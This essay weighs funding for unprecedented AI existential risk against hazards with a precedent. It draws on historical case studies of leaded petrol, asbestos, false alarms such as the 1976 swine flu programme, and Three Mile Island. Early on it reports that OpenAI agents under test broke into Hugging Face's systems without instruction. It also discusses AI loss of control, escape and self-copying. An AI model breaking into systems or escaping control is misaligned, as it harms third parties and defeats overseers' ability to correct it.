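# Weighing existential risk from advanced technology against the lessons of past technological failures

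## The allocation question

Societies do not have enough money or expert attention to reduce every danger from technology. Some dangers resemble harm from past technologies, such as poisoning by an industrial chemical or the failure of a nuclear reactor. Others have no precedent. Among these, the danger that dominates current debate is that people might lose control of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), which at worst could cause human extinction. Philosophers and economists had argued for years about how to divide a budget between familiar and unfamiliar dangers before a resignation in September 2026 made the question a public dispute.

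On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a vast body of text. He wrote on X that both companies were racing towards a self-improving superintelligence (an AI that surpasses the most capable people) and "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), publicly agreed with him the next day. Hubinger put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade at more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

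The figure was Hubinger's own, and Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* notes that Anthropic has not adopted it. Both men were forecasting the dangers of AI that did not yet exist in 2026, based on reasoning about where development leads and a few early signs. In a follow-up post quoted in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds AI*, Hubinger called the risk from current models "low" and said he feared what might come out of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their stronger successors. Coxon told CNN that the worst today's models could do was hack into something and damage infrastructure. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, without anyone telling them to. Coxon described such attacks as "warning shots" in interviews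 collected in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*.

Andrew Ng, who helped start the research group Google Brain, soon responded by calling the warnings "much more science fiction than science". Constantin (2026) reports in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* that Ng told a US Senate forum in 2023 that the odds of AI causing human extinction were roughly one in 10 million over a century. Ng accepts that AI brings real risks, including cyberattacks. He wants the industry to work on "practical engineering problems" and argues that talk of extinction could distract from that work, according to Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings 'More Science Fiction Than Science'*.

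Others made the same complaint about different harms. Albergotti (2026) argued in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself* that people who blindly believe the extinction warnings miss the dangers of economic and social destabilisation. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, wrote that rules built around "a future fantasy" leave present technology ungoverned. Prospect quotes him beside a list of harms already under way, from job losses to the theft of intellectual property. A GZERO Media column distinguished "crisis risks", which can cause panic and deaths, from the end of civilisation, and advised people who warn of doom to talk about bioweapons and cybersecurity instead.

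Some of the critics also questioned motives. Ng thinks AI companies stoke fear to win publicity and regulation that hampers their competitors, and GZERO Media notes that Anthropic and OpenAI are both preparing to sell shares to the public. Coxon denied that the warnings were a marketing stunt. A commercial motive is a fair reason to discount what a company's staff say about their product, but it has no bearing on how large the danger is. A funder who accepts Ng's claims about motives still needs an estimate of the danger from another source.

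The two camps agree on more than their tone suggests, since hardly anyone in the dispute thinks that only one sort of danger deserves attention. Arc Digital's *Fear of Hypothetical AI Scenarios Distract from the Real World Problems* is hostile to "apocalyptic fantasies" but grants that existential risk deserves some attention. As Constantin observes, the European Union's AI Act lists both sorts in one recital (a paragraph of a law's preamble), which includes cyberattacks and major accidents in critical sectors alongside AI models that escape human control or copy themselves. But a foundation with a limited budget has to divide its money between them, because a million dollars spent on research into controlling superintelligence can't also be spent on safer virus laboratories. Funders and governments must therefore decide how much of a fixed sum should go to dangers that nobody has ever seen,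 and how much to dangers similar to ones that have already done harm.

### Terms

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of another permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a collapse of civilisation from which the survivors never rebuild. A *global catastrophic risk* is a risk of very great worldwide harm from which recovery may still be possible. A pandemic that killed several hundred million people would be a global catastrophe, but it would be an existential one only if the survivors never recovered.

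*Loss of control* is a situation in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face met only the first of these conditions, since companies such as OpenAI can still switch off a system that misbehaves, as Broad and Metz (2026) point out in *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process*. Loss of control is one way extinction might come about, but a limited loss of control might do much less harm.

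An *unprecedented risk* is a danger that people infer from theory, models or early signs because nothing like it has happened. A *precedent-based risk* is a danger that people expect because earlier technologies caused harm in a similar way. Both terms describe the evidence for a danger, whereas "existential" and "global catastrophic" describe its size. The two distinctions are easy to confuse because the largest dangers tend to have no precedent.

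The same danger can include events with a precedent and events without one. Two atomic bombs destroyed two cities in 1945, but no one has seen an exchange of thousands of warheads or the climate after it. Estimates for the smaller event can draw on the historical record, while estimates for the larger one have to rely on theory. AI is starting to pose both kinds of risk. AI agents have now attacked another company's computers without authorisation, but humans have never permanently lost control of AI. Even the imagined routes to extinction involve known hazards. When an interviewer pressed Coxon on how AI would end humanity, GZERO Media reports, he spoke of a newly synthesised virus or a hacking spree against critical infrastructure. Spending on laboratory biosecurity would therefore reduce both a precedented risk and part of an unprecedented one, so some programmes will not fit in a single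 category.

Intuition is a poor guide to the division. James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told Broad and Metz that "we tolerate risks that we're used to but fear the new ones". He gave the example of people thinking airliners are more dangerous than cars, which they are not. If he is right, the public will tend to overrate a new danger such as AI. The philosopher Günther Anders, writing after Hiroshima, thought nearly the reverse. He held that people can build things whose consequences they cannot imagine, and called this disparity the "Promethean gap". Prospect's *The sirens of the AI apocalypse* applies his idea to AI, arguing that people can picture the hospitals and morgues of a pandemic, but no one has lived through a loss of control, so people can talk about it while barely imagining anything. Both effects may well be real, but they push in opposite directions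 and neither comes with an estimate of its size, which is a good reason to write the calculation down.

### Two traditions

Existential-risk studies is the younger of the two bodies of thought behind the September positions. According to Torres (2026), in *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral*, virtually everyone believed that humanity was indestructible for nearly all of Western history, and the field could not begin until that belief faded. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the field its central term in a 2002 paper, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) described how a machine more capable than its makers might escape their control. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, estimated the likelihood of a range of dangers, including a one in 30 chance that a pandemic causes an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. Writers in this tradition reason from what a technology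 could do to what might follow, because humanity could not recover from extinction and learn from it. Ord's long-term aim is "existential security", a state of the world in which existential risk is low and stays low. Critics inside AI research think that proponents of this approach are too sure of their account. Branton DeMoss, an Oxford researcher whom Broad and Metz interviewed, objects that its framework predates the rise of deep learning, the technique behind current AI, and has not changed since. A theory can predate its evidence and still be correct, but proponents do need to show which of their estimates the new evidence has changed.

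The study of technological hazards and accidents works backwards from past failures. For *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), the sociologist Barry Turner read official British inquiries and found that warning signs had usually built up for years while the organisations involved overlooked or misread them. Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of the reactor accident at Three Mile Island, argued that some systems will produce serious accidents however careful their operators are, because their parts interact in unplanned ways and one failure sets off the next too fast for anyone to step in. Ng applied this way of thinking more hopefully and practically at a conference in New Delhi, reported in NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026). He said that engineers cannot control aeroplanes perfectly, but they repeatedly found and fixed faults until flying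 became safe, and that AI is now in the middle of the same process. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* extends the comparison to railways, nuclear energy and recombinant DNA, where it argues that clear government standards with cheap procedures worked best. Bostrom and Ord start from the weak point in this approach: learning from a disaster depends on people surviving it, as most of the world does when an aeroplane crashes.

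### The expected-loss rule

Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, told Broad and Metz that if he had to worry about either an AI or a virus escaping the laboratory and killing millions, "it is no contest. The worry is the virus." Because he assumed millions of deaths in both cases, he was comparing only their probabilities. Hubinger was talking about the death of everyone. To compare a likely disaster with a much larger but less likely one, a funder needs a rule that accounts for both the probability and the number of deaths.

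The usual rule begins with the *expected loss*, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. A programme is worth the part of that loss which it takes away:

value of a programme = probability × loss × share of the risk removed

The third factor is *tractability*, or how much of a risk a given amount of extra work or money removes. It depends partly on *neglectedness*, or how little others already spend on the problem, because early researchers usually achieve more than later ones. If two programmes differ in cost, the funder divides the value of each by its cost.

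A hypothetical example shows how the factors interact. Its figures don't estimate any real danger, though it uses the actual world population of roughly 8.2 billion. Two programmes cost the same, and the funder can afford only one.

| | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | human extinction | a disaster that kills a million people |
| Probability without the programme | 1% | 50% |
| Deaths if it happens | 8.2 billion | 1 million |
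| Share of the risk removed | 0.1% | 1% |
| Expected lives saved | 82,000 | 5,000 |

Programme A lowers the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.999%, and Programme B lowers the chance of its disaster from 50% to 49.5%. B's disaster is fifty times as likely as extinction, and B removes ten times as large a share of the risk. A still saves about sixteen times as many expected lives (82,000 compared with 5,000), because extinction would kill 8,200 times as many people. This ranking depends on the probability of extinction. If A removes 0.1% of the risk, the expected lives it saves are that probability multiplied by 8.2 million (0.1% of 8.2 billion). The two programmes are therefore equal when the probability is 5,000 divided by 8.2 million, or about 0.06%, and A is the better purchase only if extinction is more likely than that.

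Hubinger's and Ng's estimates, at opposite ends of the September dispute, fall far from that line on opposite sides. Programme A saves 820,000 expected lives at Hubinger's 10% and less than one at Ng's one in 10 million. Hubinger was speaking of a decade and Ng of a century, so the true gap is even wider. They could value a human life equally and still recommend opposite budgets.

The case for A also depends on a number that nobody can check. If A removed 0.006% of the extinction risk instead of 0.1%, it would lose its advantage over B, and a funder could not measure which figure was right. For a programme like B, there may at least be evidence from earlier programmes against similar disasters. And the rule gives no weight to how the benefit is spread over the possible outcomes. The chance that B is what prevents its disaster is one in 200. The chance that A is what prevents extinction is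 one in 100,000, so anyone who chooses A must accept that the money will almost certainly change nothing.

People in this dispute disagree mainly about the inputs to the multiplication, and few would object to the multiplication itself. On the probability, Gold (2026) objects in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that nobody has observed an AI-caused extinction and no field has a track record of predicting one, so anyone who gives a figure like 10% is claiming expertise that does not exist. The size of the loss depends on whether the funder counts only people now alive or also the generations who would never be born. Including those generations can multiply the value of A many times over but barely changes the value of B. The effect of spending is uncertain for both programmes, and estimating it for A is close to guesswork. People draw on history to estimate all of these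 inputs, but they disagree about what it shows. GZERO Media recalls the panics over the printing press, radio and television, and concludes that alarm about new technology has a poor record. Someone who starts from asbestos and leaded petrol will expect the opposite, because early warnings about both were sound and governments took decades to act on them.

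## What the record of technological failures shows

The fullest collection of cases like asbestos and leaded petrol is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013. Both volumes consist largely of case studies of hazards that governments dealt with late. How much a funder can learn from them depends on how the agency chose the cases.

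### How the reports were built

For the 2001 volume, the agency picked fourteen hazards whose effects scientists already understood well enough to judge how governments had handled them. They included asbestos, benzene and the gases that damaged the ozone layer. According to the European Environment Agency's *Introduction* to that volume, each author had to explain when the first credible scientific warning came, what regulators and others did or failed to do, what losses followed and who bore them, and what later decision-makers can learn. The agency asked the authors to judge people by the spirit of their times, without hindsight.

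The European Environment Agency's *Introduction* (2013) describes much the same method for the second volume, with seven guiding questions and outside experts reviewing the chapters. The volume added leaded petrol, tobacco smoke and the mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan. It also covered technologies whose harm was still in dispute, such as mobile phones and nanotechnology.

All fourteen cases in the first volume are *false negatives*, real hazards that nobody acted on in time despite warnings. Because the agency started from hazards it knew to be harmful, its cases can show how governments mishandle sound warnings, but not how often warnings are sound.

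Many contributors had taken part in the events they describe, as the agency acknowledges. Herbert Needleman, who co-wrote the chapter on leaded petrol, did some of the research it covers, and the industry attacked him for it. His co-author David Gee, who started the project, also co-wrote the asbestos chapter and had visited asbestos plants as a trade union's safety adviser. These contributors know the material well, but they are telling one side's story. Their dates and measurements are easier to check than the motives they attribute to companies.

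### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s General Motors needed an additive to stop its new engines from knocking, which happens when petrol ignites too early. Its chemist Thomas Midgley found that tetraethyl lead worked. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, date the first warning to 1922, when the chemistry professor Mansfield Clark told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang over busy streets and be a "serious menace to the public health". When the Surgeon General asked the company whether it had considered this, Midgley replied that it had, though without experimental data, and that the average street would probably be free of detectable lead.

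By the end of 1924 at least eleven workers at three plants had died. Workers at one plant called it "the house of butterflies" because so many of them hallucinated insects. The government's Bureau of Mines then published animal tests that showed no danger to the public. General Motors had paid for the tests, and the Ethyl Corporation, which made the additive, had the right to approve the drafts.

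In May 1925 the Surgeon General held a conference on leaded petrol that lasted less than seven hours. The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use" before the public noticed. Ethyl's president called the additive an "apparent gift of God". A committee of scientists then spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers, and found "no good grounds" for a ban. It added that longer exposure might still cause chronic disease, and urged the government to keep investigating. The government did not, and for the next forty years Ethyl and General Motors paid for all the research on the additive.

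The challenge eventually came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had learned how widespread lead contamination was by having to keep it out of the samples he used to measure the age of the Earth. In 1965 he argued that people carried hundreds of times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors. Robert Kehoe, the industry's main expert, had found lead in factory workers he believed were unexposed, and later in Mexican farmers, and had concluded that such levels were natural and therefore harmless. If Patterson was right, the people Kehoe had used as a baseline were contaminated too.

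Regulation followed, partly for reasons unrelated to health. In 1970 General Motors announced that it would fit its cars with catalytic converters, which are ruined by lead. The US Environmental Protection Agency ordered a gradual reduction of lead in petrol on health grounds in 1973, and the producers fought the order up to the Supreme Court and lost. Between 1976 and 1980 the amount of lead in American petrol fell by 50% and the average American's blood lead fell by 37%. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021, 99 years after Clark's warning.

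By 1973, American cars were emitting about 200,000 tonnes of lead a year. Needleman analysed the milk teeth of more than 2,000 children and in 1979 linked lead to an average loss of about five IQ points. The industry dismissed this loss as small, but a small shift in an average has large effects at the extremes. IQ scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about 2.3% of people score below 70 and about 2.3% score above 130. If everyone loses five points, the share below 70 rises to about 4.8% and the share above 130 falls to about 1%.

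The UN Environment Programme's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) says the end of leaded petrol will prevent more than 1.2 million premature deaths and save $2.45 trillion a year. These figures must refer to the worldwide phase-out, since only a handful of countries still sold the fuel by 2016. Africanews (2021) notes that the dollar figure came from a 2010 source. The fall in Americans' blood lead levels is much firmer evidence, because researchers measured it while the lead was being withdrawn.

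### Asbestos

Asbestos mining began in Canada in 1879. Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, trace the first warning to 1898, when Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that the dust was injuring workers' lungs. Under a microscope its particles looked "sharp" and "glass-like". Policy-makers received her report and two later ones by other women inspectors, but neither refuted nor acted on them.

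In 1899 the London doctor Montague Murray saw a 33-year-old asbestos worker who said he was the only survivor of ten people in his workroom. Murray told a government inquiry about the case in 1906, but added that factories now took considerable trouble over dust, so the disease was less likely. The inquiry left asbestos off its list of industrial diseases, and nobody checked what had happened to the other nine workers. Also in 1906, a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work. By 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

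The first health study of asbestos workers came out in 1930. It found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 66% of those with at least twenty years in the job, and it probably missed many cases because it excluded people who had already quit because of illness. Britain introduced the world's first rules on asbestos dust in 1931, but they had led to only two prosecutions by 1968. By then the danger was known to be much greater. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that long-serving workers at one factory had ten times the expected rate of lung cancer. In 1960 doctors in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen that usually kills within a year. They found past exposure in 45 of 47 patients, some of whom had only played on waste dumps as children. Britain's new rules of 1969 still took no account of either cancer. Britain adopted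 a full ban in 1998, a century after Deane's report, and the European Union followed a year later.

Gee and Greenberg estimate that asbestos will cause 250,000 to 400,000 deaths in the European Union over 35 years. They also cite an estimate of the harm caused by delay in the Netherlands, which banned asbestos in 1993. A ban in 1965, when most experts had accepted the evidence on mesothelioma, would have spared about 34,000 of the 52,600 victims expected between 1969 and 2030, and saved 41 billion of the 67 billion guilders in costs. The estimate comes from a study for Greenpeace, a campaigning organisation, so the exact numbers deserve caution. But mesothelioma appears about forty years after exposure on average, so people exposed between 1965 and 1993 will go on dying long after the ban.

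### Why the delays lasted

In both histories officials mistook a lack of evidence of harm for evidence of safety. At the 1925 conference an Ohio health official, Emery Hayhurst, argued that 27 months of public use would have revealed any poisoning by leaded petrol. Slow poisoning would not have shown up by then, and nobody was measuring it. The mistake was harder to correct with asbestos, because the diseases take ten to forty years to appear. By the time studies showed the harm from the dust of the 1920s, factories were cleaner, and managers could say that the results no longer applied. Proving them wrong would take another twenty years or more. Gee and Greenberg call this gap the "latency lacuna". They also describe workers who pointed to healthy pensioners at the annual party as proof that the factory was safe, although the people who could have proved otherwise were dead or too ill to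 attend.

Companies also tried to limit the evidence of harm. The directors of Turner Brothers, the British asbestos firm whose workers Doll had studied, tried to stop him from publishing. Patterson lost a long-standing government contract and another with the American Petroleum Institute after he refused Ethyl's offer of research money. Kovarik (2005), in *ETHYL*, describes how scientists willing to support the industry received funding as leaded petrol became more profitable. Some defenders of these products, however, were more conflicted than dishonest. Hayhurst, a paid consultant to Ethyl, wrote privately a week before the conference that he agreed with a colleague who wanted to end the public use of lead. But he feared that "human progress cannot go on under such restrictions".

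The companies could wait because other people paid most of the costs. Turner Brothers' profits peaked at almost £9 million a year in 1965, while the firm paid the widows of workers with asbestosis £1 a week. Families, the health service, insurers and the owners of contaminated buildings paid the rest. This kept asbestos cheap and slowed the spread of substitutes, although some American oil refineries were using mineral wool by the 1940s. Leaded petrol also had an alternative. In 1921 Midgley drove to an engineers' meeting in a car running on petrol blended with 30% alcohol and praised the fuel there, but after General Motors invested in lead he denied that any alternative existed.

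No one in 1898 could have known about mesothelioma, and the European Environment Agency's *Conclusions* to the 2001 volume accept that nobody could have foreseen some of the harm from inaction. But officials didn't need to know about the cancers to act on the lung disease, and stricter dust control would have reduced both.

### The search for false alarms

The agency recommends the *precautionary principle*, the rule that governments should act against a potentially serious or irreversible harm before there is strong proof of it, after weighing the downsides of acting and of waiting. Critics reply that this leads to needless regulation. To support that claim, they needed examples of *false positives*, hazards that were regulated and later shown, with high confidence, not to exist as suspected. In 2001 the agency asked industry representatives for such cases and received none that it thought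 strong enough.

For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature, interviewed experts and collected 88 alleged false positives, most of them from a few books by critics of regulation. They counted a case as a false positive only if a regulator had taken measures against the suspected risk and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose it. They borrowed that phrase from the UN's climate panel, which used it to mean 67% to 95% confidence. Their list of all 88 cases divides as follows.

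| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | acid rain |
| The evidence is unsettled | 32 | mobile phones |
| There was an alarm but no regulation | 11 | the MMR vaccine and autism |
| The critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | swine flu in 1976 |

In January 1976, twelve soldiers fell ill with swine flu at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one died. The virus resembled the one behind the pandemic of 1918. Experts believed that new strains appeared in small numbers at the end of one flu season and spread widely in the next, and no new strain had ever appeared without a major epidemic. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer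 sign of a pandemic, but the committee never properly discussed this. About 40 million Americans had received the vaccine when reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, halted the programme. By mid-December officials knew of 107 cases, six of them fatal, and the disease was more common among vaccinated people. The pandemic never came, and the federal government spent over $100 million on the programme and probably about as much again on lawsuits. State and local agencies spent another $24 million.

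Ford's decision may still have been reasonable. The fairly mild flu pandemic of 1968 had cost the United States $3.9 billion. If vaccination would have entirely prevented a repeat, a $135 million programme was worth buying at any chance of a pandemic above about 3.5%. Adding the later costs raises that threshold to about 6%. A less effective vaccine would raise it further, and the calculation leaves out deaths from both flu and vaccination. The experts Ford consulted voted unanimously to go ahead, but we can't tell from the vote whether they put the chance of a pandemic above the threshold. A precaution can be a good bet even when it turns out to be a false positive. Hansen and Tickner likewise say that the decision isn't obviously wrong even in hindsight.

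The precautions in the other three cases did less harm. In 1977 the United States required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats, through a mechanism that scientists now think doesn't operate in humans. American regulators withdrew their approval of irradiated bacon in 1968 and were slow to accept food irradiation after reviews had found it safe for consumers. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize in case Southern corn leaf blight destroyed much of the harvest again, but the damage was much smaller than the year before. Only saccharin and irradiation are cases of governments restricting a product that turned out to be safe, since the flu and the blight weren't technologies.

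### How far the result holds

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives. They reach this result partly because their definition of a false positive excludes the eleven alarms that never led to regulation. Such alarms can still do damage. Fewer British parents had their children vaccinated after a small study suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism, even though health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. The morning-sickness drug Bendectin is also among the eleven. Its maker withdrew it in 1983 because of lawsuits, though studies did not support the claim that it caused birth defects.

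The standard of proof also makes false positives hard to find. Hansen and Tickner note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. With proof of safety so rare, a needless regulation can stay in the unsettled group for decades. The proportion of false alarms therefore depends on which claims are counted. It is 4 in 88, or about 5%, of all the claims, and 4 in 32, or one in eight, if only the false positives and the real risks are counted. If every unregulated alarm is also counted as false, which surely overstates the number, the proportion rises to 15 in 43, or about a third.

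A third weakness is that the study tested whether risks existed but paid much less attention to whether the response was proportionate, even though the critics' main complaint is that governments spend too much on small risks. The study counts acid rain as a real risk because it harmed some sensitive high-altitude forests in the eastern United States, but the same government assessment found that most forests were not known to have suffered. Classifying the risk as real doesn't show whether the benefit of the controls justified their cost.

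These sources can't be used to compute the ratio of false positives to false negatives. The 88 cases are claims that critics chose to make, and the false negatives are disasters that the agency chose to study, so neither is a sample of all warnings about technology. The cases also come only from health and the environment, so a dispute such as the one over the millennium bug in computers, which the agency mentioned as a possible false positive, was not assessed. Hansen sat on the report's editorial team, and the authors admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

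The study still weakens the critics' case. They had every reason to choose their best examples of false alarms, yet 28 of the 88 were real hazards, including dioxin and the destruction of the ozone layer. Published lists of false alarms are therefore unreliable, though the study doesn't establish the true rate of false alarms.

### The critics' deeper argument

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, whose books supplied several of the 88 cases, argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that societies become safer mainly through trial and error. This argument doesn't depend on counting cases. Societies that try new things learn from small failures, and the wealth they gain helps them cope with surprises. A rule that forbids trials without proof of safety also prevents discoveries that would have reduced older dangers. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong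 precautionary principle gives no guidance, because regulation creates risks of its own. For example, permitting a new drug and banning it might both cause serious harm, so a government that must avoid every action that might do so can choose neither.

Sunstein's objection holds against the strong version of the principle, but the agency's version requires governments to weigh the drawbacks of acting against those of waiting. Hansen and Tickner give the example of nitrites, which protect cured meat from botulism but can form carcinogens in the body. In 1978 the US government required less nitrite, combined with a form of vitamin C or a similar compound that blocks the reaction. Residual nitrite eventually fell to a fifth of its old level without any loss of protection. A regulator who considered only cancer or only botulism would have missed this solution.

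Nuclear power is a harder case. The risk analyst John Graham argued that fear after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident stopped reactor construction in the United States and left the country dependent on fossil fuels. Hansen and Tickner reply that utilities had already deferred 122 of 191 planned or unfinished reactors by late 1975, mostly because of rising costs and weak demand for electricity. Their reply is a good answer to the claim that precaution caused the halt, but it doesn't show how many people died from the pollution of coal plants that reactors might have replaced.

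Wildavsky's argument depends on errors being small and showing up soon enough to correct. That describes a faulty brake or a bad batch of medicine fairly well, but not asbestos, which had been in industrial use for eighty years before doctors identified its deadliest effect. By then, millions of tonnes were in buildings.

### Accidents in complex systems

Lead and asbestos did their damage through ordinary use, whereas the accidents that the sociologist Charles Perrow studied in *Normal Accidents* unfold within hours. In his terms, a system has *complex interactions* when its parts affect each other in unplanned ways, and *tight coupling* when its processes run in a fixed order with so little slack that a fault spreads at once. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since people can postpone a decision or work around it. A nuclear reactor has both properties. Perrow called accidents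 in such systems "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, though he accepted that they may be rare.

His main example was Three Mile Island. On 28 March 1979 the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped, and the reactor shut itself down as intended. A relief valve opened to release pressure and then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean the valve had closed. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Another instrument seemed to show the system held too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted. Each fault was minor, and the operators' responses made sense given what they could see. The containment building held in most of the radioactivity, and later studies found no clear effect on public health.

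Perrow doubted that better management could solve the problem. Extra safety devices add parts that can interact. Complex interactions require people on the spot who are free to investigate and improvise, but tight coupling requires everyone to follow central instructions immediately. He thought no organisation could do both, and concluded that society should abandon nuclear power.

Researchers at Berkeley, among them Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, responded by studying organisations that ran dangerous systems with very few accidents, including air traffic control, a nuclear power station and the flight decks of American aircraft carriers. These *high-reliability organisations*, as the group called them, seemed to do what Perrow thought impossible. A carrier runs by strict rank in normal conditions, but anyone on deck who sees a danger can stop a landing. Crews train constantly, back each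 other up and report their own mistakes without fear of punishment.

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of near-accidents with American nuclear weapons. He found a long series of false warnings and dangerous mishaps behind an apparently excellent record, and officers who had reasons to hide them. He judged that Perrow's theory explained more of this history. The dispute is difficult to settle because a reliable organisation and a lucky one can both have a clean record. Three Mile Island offers some support for each theory. In 1977 the same type of valve had stuck open at a reactor in Ohio, and operators there had also cut back the emergency water. An engineer at the manufacturer warned that it could happen again, but no new instructions reached Three Mile Island in time. Better handling of that warning might have prevented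 the accident, as the Berkeley group would expect. Perrow could answer that organisations receive many such memos and recognise the important one only afterwards.

### From old warnings to new dangers

The strongest lesson from these cases is that institutions can ignore warnings for decades when a danger is real, profitable to create and slow to appear, even if the warnings come from competent people with good evidence. Funders can act on this lesson without settling any of the disputes over precaution. They have reason to support research that the industry doesn't pay for, monitoring that begins before anyone is visibly ill, and rules that make producers pay for the harm they do.

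The cases are much less useful for judging whether a particular new warning is right. They give some idea of how likely a delay is if the danger is real, but a funder who hears a warning wants to know how likely the danger is to be real. Estimating that from these cases would require a count of all past warnings, including the many that came to nothing and were forgotten, and nobody has made one.

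Early warnings have also been a poor guide to the size of the harm. Deane's report concerned damaged lungs, and it took doctors another 62 years to establish that asbestos could also kill people who had never worked with it. The saccharin warning, by contrast, overstated the danger. Even after reactors had been running for years, Hansen and Tickner report, an official 1975 study put the chance of an accident like Three Mile Island at anywhere from one in 250 to one in 25,000 per reactor per year. We can't derive a probability of extinction from these histories, whether or not the habits of petrol companies and factory inspectors tell us anything about AI developers. Clark's 1922 letter did justify measuring the lead in city streets, which would have been worth doing whether he turned out to be right or wrong.

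## When a lesson from one technology applies to another

Whether a funder can learn anything about AI from leaded petrol depends on an inference that both sides of the dispute use, usually without spelling it out:

1. Technology A had feature F and failed in way W.
2. Technology B also has feature F.
3. So we should expect B to fail in way W.

Leaded petrol harmed people slowly and stayed on sale for decades after the first warnings. A new flame retardant that builds up in the body would also do its harm slowly, so a regulator who knows this history would start measuring it early. The lesson applies only if the slowness of the harm helped delay the withdrawal of leaded petrol, and if nothing about the new chemical would prevent the same effect. The regulator also needs a better reason for choosing leaded petrol as the comparison than that it ended badly.

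It is easy to draw the wrong lesson from a past technology by mistaking what caused events. In August 1939 Albert Einstein and the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard wrote to President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible. Roosevelt at first only set up a committee, though the United States went on to build the bomb. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the conclusions of Katja Grace's case study of Szilard for the institute, including that the committee doesn't appear to have caused the later acceleration of the American programme. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) describes a badly run committee whose head filed away a crucial British report without showing it to his scientists. The programme accelerated only after Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist working in Britain, flew over to find out why nobody had replied.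 The United States spent more than a hundred times as much in the last three years of the programme as in the first three. Einstein's letter may therefore be a poor model for anyone who hopes that a warning from a famous scientist will alert a government to AI.

A lesson that correctly explains a past outcome can still fail when the new technology differs from the old one. The United States and the Soviet Union eventually agreed to limit their nuclear weapons, but rival powers might not limit AI even if they understand the danger. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that extra nuclear weapons add little once a state is sure it could strike back after an attack. They see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being worth having, so a government that accepted a limit on AI would be giving up more.

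Writers can also pick the case to suit the conclusion. A Financial Times article used barbed wire and shipping containers to show how much humble inventions matter, and suggested that perhaps we should fear a warehouse program more than superhuman robots. The blog Slate Star Codex replied with an imaginary horse in 1890 that reasons from the stirrup's effect on history that horses should worry about better reins rather than the motorcar. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) inadvertently shows how much depends on the choice of case. It recommends containment and outside audits when it compares AI with nuclear weapons, but retraining and wage insurance when it compares AI with the Industrial Revolution. From a third comparison, with personal computers, the internet and mobile phones, it expects a few firms to dominate production while use spreads widely.

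### What researchers take from the nuclear record

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for articles and reports in English, then checked their reference lists for more. She included works that were mainly about the risks or governance of AI and drew explicitly on nuclear history, strategy or institutions. She left out works that barely engaged with a nuclear case, made no recommendations, or only argued for extending existing law to particular uses of AI. She sorted the rest into four problem areas.

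| Problem area | Nuclear history used | Example of a lesson for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early development | The discovery of fission and the first plans to control it | A shock can briefly make radical proposals acceptable |
| International security | Deterrence and arms races | Rivals who can sabotage each other's AI projects may hold back from seeking dominance |
| International institutions | Inspections and arms control treaties | Controlling advanced chips may be easier than inspecting software |
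| Domestic regulation | Safety rules and liability for nuclear power | Developers should have to show that certain risks stay below a set limit |

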